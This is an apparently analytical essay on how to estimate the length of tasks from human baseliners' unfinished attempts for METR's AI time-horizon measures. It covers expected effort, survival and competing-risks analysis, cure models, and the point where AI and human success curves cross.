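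Engineers use this estimate for machines, counting breakdowns instead of successes. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) gives total testing time divided by the number of failures as the customary estimate of a system's mean time between failures. Roltsch (2024) says government and industry have relied on the corresponding test for 50 years, and describes the assumption of exponential times as expedient. Engineers also give the estimate a confidence interval. For four successes in 33.5 hours, the standard 95% interval is about 3 to 31 hours per success.

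For an employer who replaces people after eight hours, 8.4 hours estimates the working time paid for per success, whatever the distribution of times. Interpreting it as the average time people would take if everyone kept working requires the exponential assumption. The log-normal and Weibull fits put that average at 7.0 and 6.4 hours.

The expected effort is also a mean, so it isn't directly comparable with a median. When METR estimated a horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, it multiplied the mean distance between disengagements (moments when the driver takes over) by $\log 2$, or 0.69, to find the point at which half of drives would have failed. For the invented task, the same conversion turns 8.4 hours into 5.8 hours, the exponential median.

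### How computer scientists score runs that fail

Researchers who compare algorithms also have runs that never reach the goal. COCO is a platform for testing optimisation algorithms, which search for the lowest value of a function. In *COCO*, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) measure runtime as the number of times an algorithm evaluates the function before it reaches a target. A run that misses the target has no runtime, so they imagine restarting the algorithm until it succeeds. Their average runtime is the total number of evaluations in all runs divided by the number of successful runs. The measure dates from 1997 and is also called "success performance" or ERT.

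Hansen and colleagues also simulate the restarts to see how much the total varies. They pick runs at random, with replacement, until they pick a successful one, then add up the evaluations from all the runs they picked. Applying this procedure to the seven baseliners gives a very skewed distribution. The employer pays for 6 hours or less in 61% of cases and for 19 hours or more in about 10%. The median is 6 hours and the mean is 8.4.

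COCO runs each algorithm on several versions of a problem. A companion paper, also titled *COCO* (2016), says that simulated restarts are valid only if these versions can count as random repetitions. The equivalent condition for baseliners is that the next person hired resembles the people already tested. If METR recruited beyond its employees' professional networks, the success rate, and therefore the expected effort, might change.

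Another common score gives each failure a fixed penalty. Hutter, Hoos and colleagues (2014), in *ParamILS*, wanted to find settings that make an algorithm run faster. They used the penalised average runtime, a plain mean in which every unsuccessful run counts as ten times the time limit. On the invented task, E, F and G would count as 80 hours each:

$$\frac{2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 3 \times 80}{7} \approx 36.4 \text{ hours}$$

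With a penalty of twice the limit, the result would be 9 hours. The penalty reflects how much the researchers dislike a time-out, not an estimate of how long anyone would have taken. Hutter and colleagues had a good reason to penalise time-outs. When they minimised median runtime instead, the resulting settings timed out on a large minority of problems, because the median doesn't depend on how badly the slower half does.

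*Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) describes the version with a factor of ten as among the most common measures for choosing between algorithms. It also warns that scores from different sets of problems can differ too much to compare, so it rescales each score against those of a perfect selector and the best single algorithm. Rescaling would not help with time horizons, because the rescaled score is no longer in hours.

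### The effect of the time budget

With a budget of 3.5 hours, the invented task would have had two successes in 21.5 hours of work, and the expected effort would rise from 8.4 to 10.8 hours. To see the effect without the noise of seven attempts, take log-normal times with a median of 8 hours and a standard deviation of 0.78 in the logged times:

| Time budget | Success rate | Success-only average | Expected effort |
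|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 19% | 2.6 hours | 20.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours | 12.7 hours |
| 16 hours | 81% | 6.2 hours | 10.9 hours |

The two rules err in opposite directions. A short budget removes slow successes, which lowers the average time of the remaining ones. It also stops many people who had nearly finished, and the employer has to pay someone else to start over, which raises the expected effort per success. With a two-hour budget, the expected effort would be 52 hours.

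On other tasks, a shorter budget reduces the expected effort per success. Suppose half of all people see a trick and finish in an hour, and the other half never see it. If the employer replaces anyone who hasn't finished after one hour, the expected effort is two hours. If the employer waits eight hours, it is nine hours. With no limit, the expected effort is infinite, because half of all people would never finish.

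Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that their runtimes depend heavily on when runs stop. They see this as an advantage if stopping is part of using the algorithm in practice. If the benchmark imposes the limit, restarts may not reflect real performance, and the result is likely to be too pessimistic when the success rate is below one half. F and G stopped because of an imposed limit, and a real employer might well have given them a ninth hour.

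The rule handles E's decision to stop more easily than survival analysis does. It doesn't matter how long E would have needed, because the employer paid for 2.5 hours and got nothing. If a phone call had ended the attempt instead and METR had excluded E, the expected effort would fall only to 7.8 hours.

Wrong answers are no harder to include. In the earlier example, people work for an hour and then guess, and one guess in three is right, so the expected effort per success is three hours. The employer must be able to recognise the right answer to know when to stop hiring.

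### When almost nobody succeeds

As the success rate approaches zero, the expected effort grows without limit, roughly as the time budget divided by the success rate. It also grows much faster than the time one person would need. With the same spread of times and an eight-hour budget:

| Success rate | One person continues | A new person every eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.8 hours | 12.7 hours |
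| 10% | 29 hours | 78 hours |
| 1% | 67 hours | about 800 hours |

A typical person would finish the hardest task in the table in about 49 hours, and the average would be 67 hours. Under the rule, it becomes an 800-hour task because almost everyone loses their job after the first day, and their progress is lost.

The estimate is also very unstable at low success rates. If one of seven people finishes after 6 hours and the other six run out of time at 8 hours, the expected effort is 54 hours. If a second person had also finished after 6 hours, it would be 26 hours. If nobody had finished, there would be no estimate, and a group of seven has a 48% chance of this when one person in ten can do the task. Larger groups still leave a lot of doubt. Hansen and colleagues point out that four successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none at the 5% level.

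If METR used expected effort for its suite but kept researchers' estimates for tasks that nobody completes, one lucky success would change a task's length from a researcher's estimate to around 54 hours. The estimate would presumably be of how long a capable person needs, so the two numbers would measure different things.

### Are these hours a measure of length?

Expected effort adds up the hours of separate people who don't build on each other's work. Suppose everyone who tries a puzzle either solves it or gives up after an hour, and one person in 100 solves it. The expected effort is 100 hours, but an employer who put 100 people on it at once would have a 63% chance of getting an answer within the hour.

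This conflicts with METR's idea of a long task. On its current measurements page, METR says that solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The 100 hours spent on the puzzle partly reflect how few people have the necessary skill, which Rein wanted to factor out, and they aren't evidence that the puzzle takes sustained work.

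Calling it a one-hour puzzle would hide how hard it is, though. Someone who has to pay for a solution needs to know the expected effort, whether a person or an AI system does the work. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calculates this in money for AI models by dividing the cost of one attempt by the model's success rate. The cost is infinite if the model never succeeds. For people, the paper assumes that qualified experts are nearly always right, so it takes the cost of a correct answer to be the cost of the expert's time. This understates the cost of human work where experts often fail. On tasks like METR's longer ones, where roughly half the attempts fail, the true human cost would be about twice as high if failures take as long as successes, and higher still if people work until their time runs out.

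## What if people give up because the task is hard for them?

Unlike the expected effort per success, the median depends on why E stopped. Survival analysis treats E like anyone else who had worked for 2.5 hours without finishing, but E may have quit because the task was going badly. If so, the stopping is informative, meaning that people who stop would have needed a different amount of time from those who continue.

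Suppose 100 people attempt a task and 40 of them quit after an hour. Of the other 60, 40 finish after two hours and 20 after five. The Kaplan-Meier median is two hours, because two thirds of the people still working finish then. If the 40 left at random for better-paid work, that median is correct, since two thirds of them would also have finished after two hours. But if they left because they were stuck and would have needed ten hours, only 40 of the 100 people can do the task in two hours, and the true median is five. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.7 hours in both cases. If everyone had kept working until they finished, the geometric mean of all 100 times would also be 2.7 hours in the first case, but 4.6 hours in the second.

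METR's records would be identical whether people quit because the task was hard for them or for unrelated reasons, and more attempts would not help distinguish the two. David Cox, and later Tsiatis (1975) in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved that recorded times alone can never rule out that people stopped for unrelated reasons. Knowing that people left for better-paid work doesn't settle the matter either, because under METR's pay scheme, another task looked more profitable mainly to people who were stuck.

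The size of the error depends on how many people quit and how strongly quitting is related to speed. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves*, calculated it for a population of five equally large groups, the fastest of which finishes at five times the rate of the slowest. When the slowest group also quits at five times the rate of the fastest, 63% of people quit before finishing. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share who still need more time is then 44% when the true share would be 50% if nobody quit, and 9% when it would be 20%. As a result, the estimated median is about 14% too short, and the estimated time by which 80% finish is about 31% too short. When the faster groups quit more often, the curve is too high and the task looks longer than it is.

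Slud and Rubinstein found noticeable errors only when many people stopped early and stopping was strongly related to how long they would have needed to finish. Many attempts at METR's longer tasks failed, and the pay scheme gives some reason to expect a strong relation there.

### Quitting as an ending of its own

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a patient in a cancer study dies of heart disease. Competing risks analysis treats that death as a separate outcome, without estimating when the patient would have died of cancer. A baseliner's attempt can likewise end in success, a wrong answer or quitting, and the analysis treats each as a separate outcome. Running out of time still counts as censoring, because METR imposed the limit.

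Each ending $k$ has its own hazard $\lambda_k(t)$, the rate at which people still working reach it. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes these hazards as the forces that draw a patient out of the initial state. The share of people who have reached ending $k$ by time $t$ is its cumulative incidence:

$$I_k(t) = \int_0^t \lambda_k(u)\,G(u)\,du$$

where $G(u)$ is the share of people whose attempts have not yet ended in any way. As *Semiparametric regression on cumulative incidence function with interval-censored competing risks data* explains, researchers can estimate both quantities from what they observe. They don't have to assume anything about what the people who quit would have done later.

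On the invented task, the cumulative incidence of success is 14% at 2 hours, 29% at 3, 43% at 4 and 57% at 6. At the end of the budget, 57% have succeeded, 14% have quit and 29% are still working. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of success within eight hours was higher, at 66%, because that method treats E as still able to finish. The cumulative incidence passes 50% at 6 hours, which matches the median with failures ranked last. These two methods agree whenever everyone has the same time budget, but competing risks analysis also works when budgets differ.

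It also works well for wrong answers, because nobody has to judge whether someone who submitted a wrong answer after three hours would have got it right after four.

The disadvantage is that the result depends on how often people quit. Suppose people who are still working finish at a constant rate of 0.12 per hour. If nobody quits, half of those who started have succeeded after 5.8 hours. If people also quit at a rate of 0.04 per hour, it takes 6.9 hours for half to succeed. If they quit at 0.12 per hour, the share who succeed approaches 50% but never reaches it. A change in the bonuses could move METR from one of these cases to another, even with the same task and people.

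*Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* recommends that researchers state which question they are answering, for example whether they want the incidence of an event when a competing event, here giving up, can also occur, or what would happen if they could eliminate the competing event. An employer whose staff are free to leave may want the first, but someone who wants to know how long the work takes needs the second, which competing risks analysis does not provide.

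### People who could never finish

Some people who quit might not have finished in any amount of time. J. W. Boag proposed a model for this in 1949, to estimate the share of cancer patients whom treatment had cured. A cured patient never dies of the disease, so the survival curve levels off above zero. In the same way, a cure model for baseliners assumes that a share $\pi$ will never complete the task:

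$$S(t) = \pi + (1 - \pi)\,S_0(t)$$

Here $S_0(t)$ is the survival curve of the people who can. The terminology is unfortunate, because the "cured" are the people who fail.

The model's advantage for METR is that it separates the share of people who can do a task from the time those people need, whereas a single median combines them. If Rein wants task length to exclude differences in expertise, the median under $S_0$ is a natural candidate.

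A short budget makes the two hard to separate. The table shows two versions of a task. In one, everyone can finish, with log-normal times, a median of 8 hours and a standard deviation of 0.78 in the logged times. In the other, 40% of people can never finish, and the rest are faster and vary less:

| | Everyone can finish | 40% never can |
|---|---|---|
| Finished within 2 hours | 4% | 2% |
| Finished within 4 hours | 19% | 19% |
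| Finished within 6 hours | 36% | 38% |
| Finished within 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| Finished within 16 hours | 81% | 60% |
| Median of those who can finish | 8.0 hours | 5.1 hours |

With an eight-hour budget, METR would see only the first four rows. Even if these two versions were the only possibilities, METR would typically need 100 to 140 attempts at this one task before the data favoured the right version by 20 to 1. With a 16-hour budget, about a dozen attempts would be enough.

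In the best-fitting log-normal cure model for the invented task, about a third of people never finish, and the median for the rest is 3.6 hours. The median across everyone is about 4.7 hours, compared with 5.5 hours for the ordinary log-normal fit. The seven outcomes are only 1.6 times as probable under the cure model as under the ordinary fit, even though the cure model has an extra parameter. The data therefore don't show whether F and G were slow or unable to finish.

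Kwa and colleagues confirmed that every task was possible by having at least one person complete it, though often in-house or outside normal baseline conditions. So $\pi$, the share of people who can never finish, is below 100% on every task, but it could still be high.

The standard cure model also doesn't solve the original problem, because it assumes that quitting is unrelated to whether a person could finish. People who realise they can't do the task are presumably the most likely to quit. The model can include a separate quitting rate for them, but that adds another quantity that is hard to estimate from the recorded times.

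Changes in the hazard are similarly ambiguous. If people still working after six hours finish at a lower rate than people still working after three, they may be getting tired, or the most able people may already have finished. Zhao raises the equivalent problem for curves that plot success rates against task length. Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves of this kind and found a shape parameter of about 0.37 for humans, which looks like a risk of failure that falls during a task, but differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Zhao shows that repeated runs of an AI agent on the same task can separate the two explanations. METR can't do this with baseliners, because a person remembers the first attempt.

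### Giving more weight to similar people

If METR knows something about the people who quit, it can compare them with similar people who continued. Suppose 20 people attempt a task. Eight have used the relevant tool before, and all of them finish in two hours. Of the 12 who have not, six quit after an hour and six finish in five hours. The Kaplan-Meier median is two hours, because eight of the 14 people still working finish then. But half of the people without experience quit, so each one who stayed should count twice, once for themselves and once for someone who quit. After this correction, eight people finish in two hours and 12 in five, so the median is five hours.

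James Robins and Andrea Rotnitzky developed the general method, inverse probability of censoring weighting, in 1992. Each person who is still working gets a weight of one divided by their estimated probability of not having quit by then. With only a few groups, a simpler way to get the same answer, described by Slud and Rubinstein, is to compute a Kaplan-Meier curve for each group and average the curves in proportion to group size.

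The method assumes that among people who look alike in the records, quitting is unrelated to how long they would have needed. This is weaker than assuming it for everyone, but it could still be false. If the six who quit were the least able of the 12 people without experience, the corrected median would still be too low for some tasks. The method also requires somebody similar to have continued, because if all 12 had quit, METR would have nobody from that group to weight.

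A person's progress when they quit is probably more useful to record than their years of experience. Suppose a reviewer watches the recordings of the invented task and concludes that E, after 2.5 hours, was about as far along as F and G. E's weight then goes to F and G, and the median is 6 hours. If E was about as far along as B and C, the weight goes to them and the median is 4 hours. Kaplan-Meier divides E's weight equally among all five.

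Weighting may also change little. Slud and Rubinstein tried a similar adjustment on 167 patients with advanced prostate cancer who had died of cardiovascular causes. They treated heart attacks as the event and deaths from strokes and embolisms as censoring. Adjusting for eight variables, including age and blood pressure, moved the survival curve by at most 0.006. They point out that some dependence could remain among patients with the same recorded characteristics, and that it could not be detected from the data.

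### How wrong could the median be?

One can calculate the median under the two most extreme assumptions about the people who quit, rather than choosing one. If E was about to finish, the median of the seven is 4 hours, and if E would never have finished, it is 6 hours. Any other assumption about E gives a median between these limits. The limits cover only the uncertainty about E, not the noise from having only seven people.

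The range widens quickly as more people quit. If F and G had also given up after 2.5 hours, the median could be anywhere from 2.5 to 6 hours. If D had given up then too, the median would have no upper limit, because four of the seven people might never have finished. Many of METR's longer tasks probably have no upper limit on their medians for the same reason.

Statisticians call these extremes Peterson bounds. Slud and Rubinstein consider them generally too broad to be useful, and propose a way to narrow them. Let $\rho$ be the rate at which people who quit would have finished if they had carried on, divided by the rate for people who did carry on. Kaplan-Meier assumes $\rho = 1$, and the two extremes correspond to $\rho = 0$ and an infinite $\rho$. On the invented task, their estimate of the share who need more than 4 hours is

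$$\hat S(4) = \frac{1}{7}\left(3 + \frac{4}{4+\rho} \times \frac{3}{3+\rho}\right)$$

The 3 represents D, F and G, who were still working after 4 hours. The product is the estimated chance that E would also have been working after B and C finished. With $\rho = 1$, the estimated share of people still working after 4 hours is 0.514, which is the Kaplan-Meier value. The estimated median is 6 hours as long as this share is above one half, which is true for any $\rho$ below 1.42. The median falls to 4 hours only if E would have finished at a rate at least 42% higher than the people who stayed. I find that hard to believe of someone who gave up, so uncertainty about E gives little reason to doubt the 6-hour estimate.

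In the prostate cancer data, the Kaplan-Meier curve was at 31% after 51 months, with Peterson bounds of 17% and 43%. Assuming that $\rho$ lay between one half and two narrowed the range to 26%–36%. The analyst has to choose and defend the limits for $\rho$, because no formula supplies them. *Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer* uses bounds to examine whether falling deaths from heart disease hid progress against cancer in the United States.

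### Separating ability from speed

In educational testing, students also run out of time, skip questions and stop trying. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* (Tijmstra and Bolsinova, 2018) lists three common ways to treat questions a student never reached: ignoring them, marking them wrong, or modeling why they are missing. METR has much the same options for failed attempts.

The most popular model of test answers and times comes from van der Linden (2007), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*. Each person $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and a speed $v_i$. Each question $j$ has a difficulty $d_j$ and a typical log time $\ell_j$:

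$$P(\text{correct}) = c_j + (1 - c_j)\,\Phi\big(a_j(\theta_i - d_j)\big), \qquad \log T_{ij} \sim N(\ell_j - v_i,\ s_j^2)$$

The constant $c_j$ is the chance of guessing correctly, $a_j$ measures how sharply the question separates strong people from weak ones, and $s_j$ is the spread of the logged times. A second layer allows ability and speed to correlate across people, and difficulty and time to correlate across questions. Because of these correlations, a person's times help estimate their ability, and their answers help estimate their speed.

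Applying this to baselines would give each task two numbers: a typical time and a success rate. In the earlier example, where everyone works for an hour and one guess in three is right, these would be one hour and one third. This also answers Filan's worry about differential equations and multiplication, because they can have the same typical time and very different difficulties.

The 2005 version of van der Linden's paper describes a computerised test that adapted to each student. Ability and speed were uncorrelated, but more able students still spent considerably more time because the test gave them harder questions, which took longer. If METR assigned its hardest tasks to its best people, a simple comparison of times could make those people look slow.

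Some of the model's assumptions don't fit METR's data well. Van der Linden assumes that people work at a constant speed and that the time limit is generous enough for them to finish. He also assumes that once we know a person's ability and speed, the time they take on a question doesn't help predict whether they answer it correctly. But a baseliner who misunderstands a task may well take longer than usual and then submit a wrong answer.

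Researchers have extended the approach to people who stop. *A Multiprocess Item Response Model for Not-Reached Items due to Time Limits* (Ulitzsch, von Davier and Pohl, 2019) uses response times to distinguish students who ran out of time from those who quit. Ulitzsch's dissertation on the subject describes quitting as a survival process that depends on a third trait, endurance. For skipped questions, *A model-based approach to the disentanglement and differential treatment* (Ulitzsch, Zhang and Pohl, 2024) separates students who were not engaged from those who gave up because they couldn't solve the problem. METR would need to make the same distinction to apply its principled reason for dropping failures.

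These models need many answers from each person. A student who stops early on a 40-question test leaves a record of their speed and accuracy on the earlier questions. METR's baseliners each made far too few attempts for the models to estimate three traits per person.

The estimates also depend on how people chose to work. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* explains that someone who focused more on accuracy would appear more able and slower. A bonus for the fastest baseliner presumably makes people appear faster and less able.

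### Collecting better baselines

Every method so far replaces missing information with an assumption. METR could instead collect some of that information, for example by asking people who stop why they stopped and how much longer they think they would have needed. Their answers must not affect their pay, or people will learn to give the answers that earn them more. If METR knew the reasons, it could treat interruptions as ordinary censoring and use bounds only for the people who were stuck.

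*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, covers the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and the test conditions. It also requires a brief justification if the summary of human performance is neither the mean nor the same measure as for the AI model, so a geometric mean of only the successful attempts would need one. For estimating task length, the most useful addition to the standard would be a list of every attempt with its duration and how it ended.

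The pay should not reward people for leaving a hard task. Paying only for time worked would remove the success bonus that draws people to easier tasks, but it would also remove a reason to work quickly. It might be better to keep the bonus and book each person for the full eight hours, with no other task available until the time is up. RE-Bench comes closer to this because its attempts last a fixed eight hours. If METR also logged people's scores as they worked, it could see when each person first passed a given threshold.

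METR could also learn about people who quit by randomly varying the bonus for staying. Suppose that with a small bonus, 40 out of 100 people quit and 50 succeed, while with a large one, 10 quit and 65 succeed. With the large bonus, 30 more people stay and 15 more succeed. So half of the people who stay only for the large bonus succeed, compared with five in six of those who stay for the small one. This comparison assumes that the bonus affects only who stays, not how well they work.

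It is an example of a more general way around Tsiatis's result. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which additional variables let us recover the relation between finishing and stopping times. The conditions restrict how those variables can affect the times, and checking them would take far more than seven attempts.

METR should screen people for expertise before they attempt a task, for example with a short test on the tools the task requires. It could then exclude unqualified people without looking at their results. How strict the screening should be depends on the purpose. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI system. That is reasonable for comparing AI with people in general.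 But nearly everyone in such a sample would fail a task that requires custom code for a graphics processor, and their failures would be of little use in estimating how long the work takes.

Random time budgets would help to separate slow people from people who can never finish. If METR gave a random quarter of baseliners 16 hours instead of eight, who got the eight-hour limit would still be unrelated to ability, and the longer attempts would show what happens after eight hours. The choice has to be random because if METR extended the budget only for people who seemed close to finishing, those left with eight hours would be slower than average, and the limit would again be related to ability.

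The most direct remedy is to invite people who quit to resume. If E came back, METR would learn where the invented task's median lies between 4 and 6 hours. E had 5.5 hours left, so at $80 an hour this would cost at most $440 before bonuses.

METR could invite people back for just a random fifth of the 272 failed attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, or about 54 attempts. Even if each took another eight hours at $100 an hour, the cost would be around $43,000 before bonuses, less than a third of what METR had already spent on baselining. Each resumed attempt would count as five failed ones, a weight METR would know because it chose the sampling rate. Some people would refuse, and they may be the ones who were most stuck. Others might see the solution at once after a night's sleep, so METR should invite them back soon after they quit.

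## Can human success rates replace completion times?

Researchers can also give everyone the same amount of time and measure how well they do, or compare how often people and AI systems succeed. Neither method requires estimating how long an unfinished attempt would have taken.

### Fixing the time instead of the score

METR already does this for RE-Bench, its set of open-ended machine learning problems, where people have eight hours to get the best score they can. Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark for AI systems at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. OpenAI's o3 reached it in 40% of its runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4%.

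A slow or stuck person gets a low score, which counts towards the average. If the pass mark were the median score instead, half of the people would reach it within eight hours, so eight hours would be the median time to reach it across everyone who tried. This median time is one of the target quantities discussed earlier, and finding it this way doesn't require survival analysis.

One very high score can pull the average well above what a typical person achieves. Suppose seven people score 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 180. The average is 50, which only two of them reach, while four reach the median of 30. The seven-hour minimum could also raise the pass mark, because if some people left early when they were stuck, their low scores are missing and AI systems have to match the people who persisted. RE-Bench baseliners were also allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

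The method requires a task with graded scores. On a pass-or-fail task like the invented one, it gives only the share of people who succeeded in eight hours, which is four out of seven, or 57%. An AI system that succeeds in six of eight runs has a higher rate, 75%, but seven people are too few to show that it is better. We also can't tell from the 57% how long the task is. Most people might need about eight hours, or the task might take an hour but be impossible for 43% of people.

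A result measured under a fixed time limit applies only to that limit. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents write training data for other models. When the agent Kimi K3 had 180 minutes instead of 45, its average score rose from 0.18 to 0.54, and it did best on a different group of tasks. Ranking tasks by human success rate might likewise give a different order with a four-hour limit than with an eight-hour one.

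*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which has AI models build other AI agents, compares human and AI scores directly. Two people attempted each task with a soft four-hour limit and an AI coding assistant. The better of the two beat the AI system on most tasks. Every human attempt counted, but the AI system's score was the average of three successful builds, so the comparison leaves out the AI system's failed builds.

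### The baseliners' own time horizon

Kwa and colleagues also fitted their logistic curve to the baseliners, treating the baseliners as another AI system. The baseliners' 50% time horizon was about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues had expected about eight, because METR paid people for up to eight hours, and a person given that long should have a horizon of roughly the same length.

They consider the 1.5 hours artificially low because many failures seemed to result from the pay scheme. They also warn that the human horizon isn't directly comparable with those of AI systems. If it were, o3's horizon of 110 minutes in the same paper would already exceed the human one.

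But even if nobody quit, the human curve would cross 50% before eight hours, because the task lengths are averages of successful times only. In the earlier example, half of all qualified people finish a task within eight hours, but the successful attempts average 4.3 hours, so the curve would cross 50% at 4.3 hours. Under the higher estimate of how much people's times vary, it would cross at 2.9 hours. Dropping failures from the task lengths could therefore explain a large part of the gap between 8 and 1.5 hours. Quitting, guessing and lack of expertise would have to explain the remaining factor of roughly two to three.

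### Where the AI curve crosses the human one

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an early 2026 LessWrong post and the source of the 444-billion-minute figure mentioned earlier, defines an AI system's horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses the human one. The AI system succeeds more often than the baseliners on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. The post argues that a fixed 50% threshold is a strange test of whether AI has reached human level, because people also succeed less than half the time on long tasks. METR's fit gives them a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task.

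Write $h$ and $\beta$ for the AI system's 50% horizon and slope, as before, and $h_H$ and $\beta_H$ for the baseliners'. The two success rates are equal when

$$\beta\,(\log h - \log t) = \beta_H\,(\log h_H - \log t)$$

and solving for $t$ gives the crossing point:

$$t^* = h \times \left(\frac{h}{h_H}\right)^{\beta_H/(\beta - \beta_H)}$$

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the baseliners. Each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by 0.56 and the baseliners' by 0.68. GPT-5 is more likely to succeed on shorter tasks, but the baseliners are more likely to succeed on tasks longer than 269 minutes, or about 4.5 hours, where the two curves cross.

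On the same data, the crossing point doubled every 1.9 months and the 50% horizon every 6.8 months. If both trends continued, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon in December 2026 by the first measure and in November 2030 by the second.

Most of this difference follows from the formula. If the slopes stay the same, each doubling of $h$ produces $\beta/(\beta - \beta_H)$ doublings of $t^*$. With GPT-5's slope, this ratio is about three, so a 50% horizon that doubles every 6.8 months gives a crossing point that doubles every 2.3 months. The faster trend is therefore mostly the same progress on a different scale, not independent evidence that AI is improving faster than METR reports. The crossing point is still useful for estimating when AI systems will outperform METR's baseliners.

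### Why the answer can be 444 billion minutes

The exponent in the formula has $\beta - \beta_H$ in its denominator, so when the two slopes are close, small changes in either one move the crossing point a great deal. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 0.68 for the baseliners. The curves are therefore nearly parallel and don't meet until 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. At that length, both curves put the chance of success at only a few in a million.

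If Opus 4.5's slope were 5% steeper and its 50% horizon stayed the same, the crossing point would be about 19 years. If the slope were 5% shallower, the curves would never cross on long tasks, and the horizon would be infinite. METR's data are very unlikely to determine the slope to within 5%, since the confidence interval for the 50% horizon alone runs from under two hours to over twenty hours.

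The result also depends on how hard the baseliners tried. The author repeated the calculation with hypothetical people who succeed 50% of the time on 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, and no more often than before on one-minute tasks:

| | METR's baseliners | Stronger baseliners |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 440 minutes | 39.4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 444 billion minutes | 35.9 minutes |

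Even the order of the two systems changes. Nobody knows how well METR's baseliners would have done with better incentives. The usual 50% horizon leaves out their failures, while the crossing point counts every failure as evidence of what people can't do.

The author agrees that METR needs better human baselines, but argues that the date when AI overtakes people is more stable. The author projects that AI systems will outperform METR's baseliners at every task length starting in September 2026. That date moves to December 2026 if people succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, and to April 2027 if they succeed on 80%.

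These dates come from fitting a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date whatever the data. The hyperbola scored better than an exponential in a standard statistical comparison, with a weight of 0.99 against 0.01, but the author warns that this result depends heavily on which AI systems are included. Extending the trend in the slopes instead gives a date of around 2029, with wide error bars.

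### The author's exchange with a critic

A commenter asked for evidence that Claude was already a superhuman coder. The author replied that the post doesn't claim this. Claude has basically caught up with METR's existing baseliners, the author said, but that doesn't make it better than well-motivated engineers.

The commenter also suspected that Claude's figure reflects surprisingly poor results on some tasks much shorter than its horizon. Claude's 50% horizon is 10.6 times its 80% horizon, compared with 3.5 to 6.8 times for the OpenAI models the commenter listed. The author agrees that Claude is slightly less reliable on short tasks than the GPT-5 models, but points out that it still beats the baseliners on those tasks. I think the commenter has found a flaw in the measure, because a system could gain a longer horizon partly by getting worse at easy tasks. If two AI systems have the same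 50% horizon, the one that fails more short tasks has a flatter curve, which moves its crossing point further out.

They disagreed mainly about the trend. The commenter saw no consistent change in the ratios before Opus 4.5, and so saw no reason to expect the slopes to catch up with the human slope. The author replied that METR's fitted slopes for OpenAI's models show a trend, at a significance level of about 0.04. Across all companies, the trend was significant only when Opus 4.5 was included.

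The commenter also asked what it would mean for a hired person to have a 50% chance of completing a year-long task. The author answered that people can do long tasks reliably if the work is mostly repetitive, but the longest tasks on METR's trend may be more like proving a difficult theorem. If so, even people would have a low success rate, and requiring a 50% success rate from an AI system would be a higher standard than human level.

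### Two kinds of survival curve

The human success curve also appears in a debate about AI agents, which uses the terms of survival analysis in a different way. Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of work a person would need. If so, the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

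Ord's curves look like the ones used earlier for unfinished attempts, but the axis and the event are different:

| | Survival over working time | Survival over task length |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Hours one person has worked on one task | Human time assigned to different tasks |
| Event | Success | Failure |
| Height of the curve | Share who have not finished yet | Share of attempts that succeed |
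| What the invented task contributes | A whole curve, from seven attempts | One point: 57% at 3.46 hours |

Ord noticed that the human curve falls more slowly than it would with a constant failure rate. If people succeed half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, their success rate on 12-hour tasks should be about 6%, but it was above 20%. One explanation Ord gave is that people may be better than AI at recovering from mistakes. Another is that the curve mixes people of different ability, which would slow its fall even if each person had a constant failure rate.

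Hamilton's Weibull curves, which gave the shape of 0.37 for people mentioned earlier, also belong to this second kind. The best AI systems had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9, and a shape below 1 means that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. He pointed out that people with the same 50% horizon as an AI agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. For example, if both had a two-hour horizon, people with a shape of 0.37 would have a 22% chance of succeeding on a 16-hour task, compared with 9% for an AI agent with a shape of 0.6. On a 15-minute task, people would have a 73% chance and the AI agent 82%.

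The 0.37 can't be used to correct for unfinished baselines because it describes how success rates differ between tasks, not how long people take on one task. The Weibull distribution fitted to the invented task had a shape of 1.72. Using a shape of 0.37 instead, with a median of 6 hours, would imply that 13% of people finish the task in the first five minutes.

### What a curve over task length can't show

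As Zhao points out, the failure rate can fall with task length even if people or agents don't become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks have a failure rate of 1 per hour and half have a rate of 0.1 per hour, and that neither rate changes during a task. The success rate is then 64% on one-hour tasks, 34% on four-hour tasks and 31% on five-hour tasks. The failure rate appears to drop from 0.45 per hour in the first hour to 0.12 in the fifth, because most successful attempts at long tasks are at those with the lower rate.

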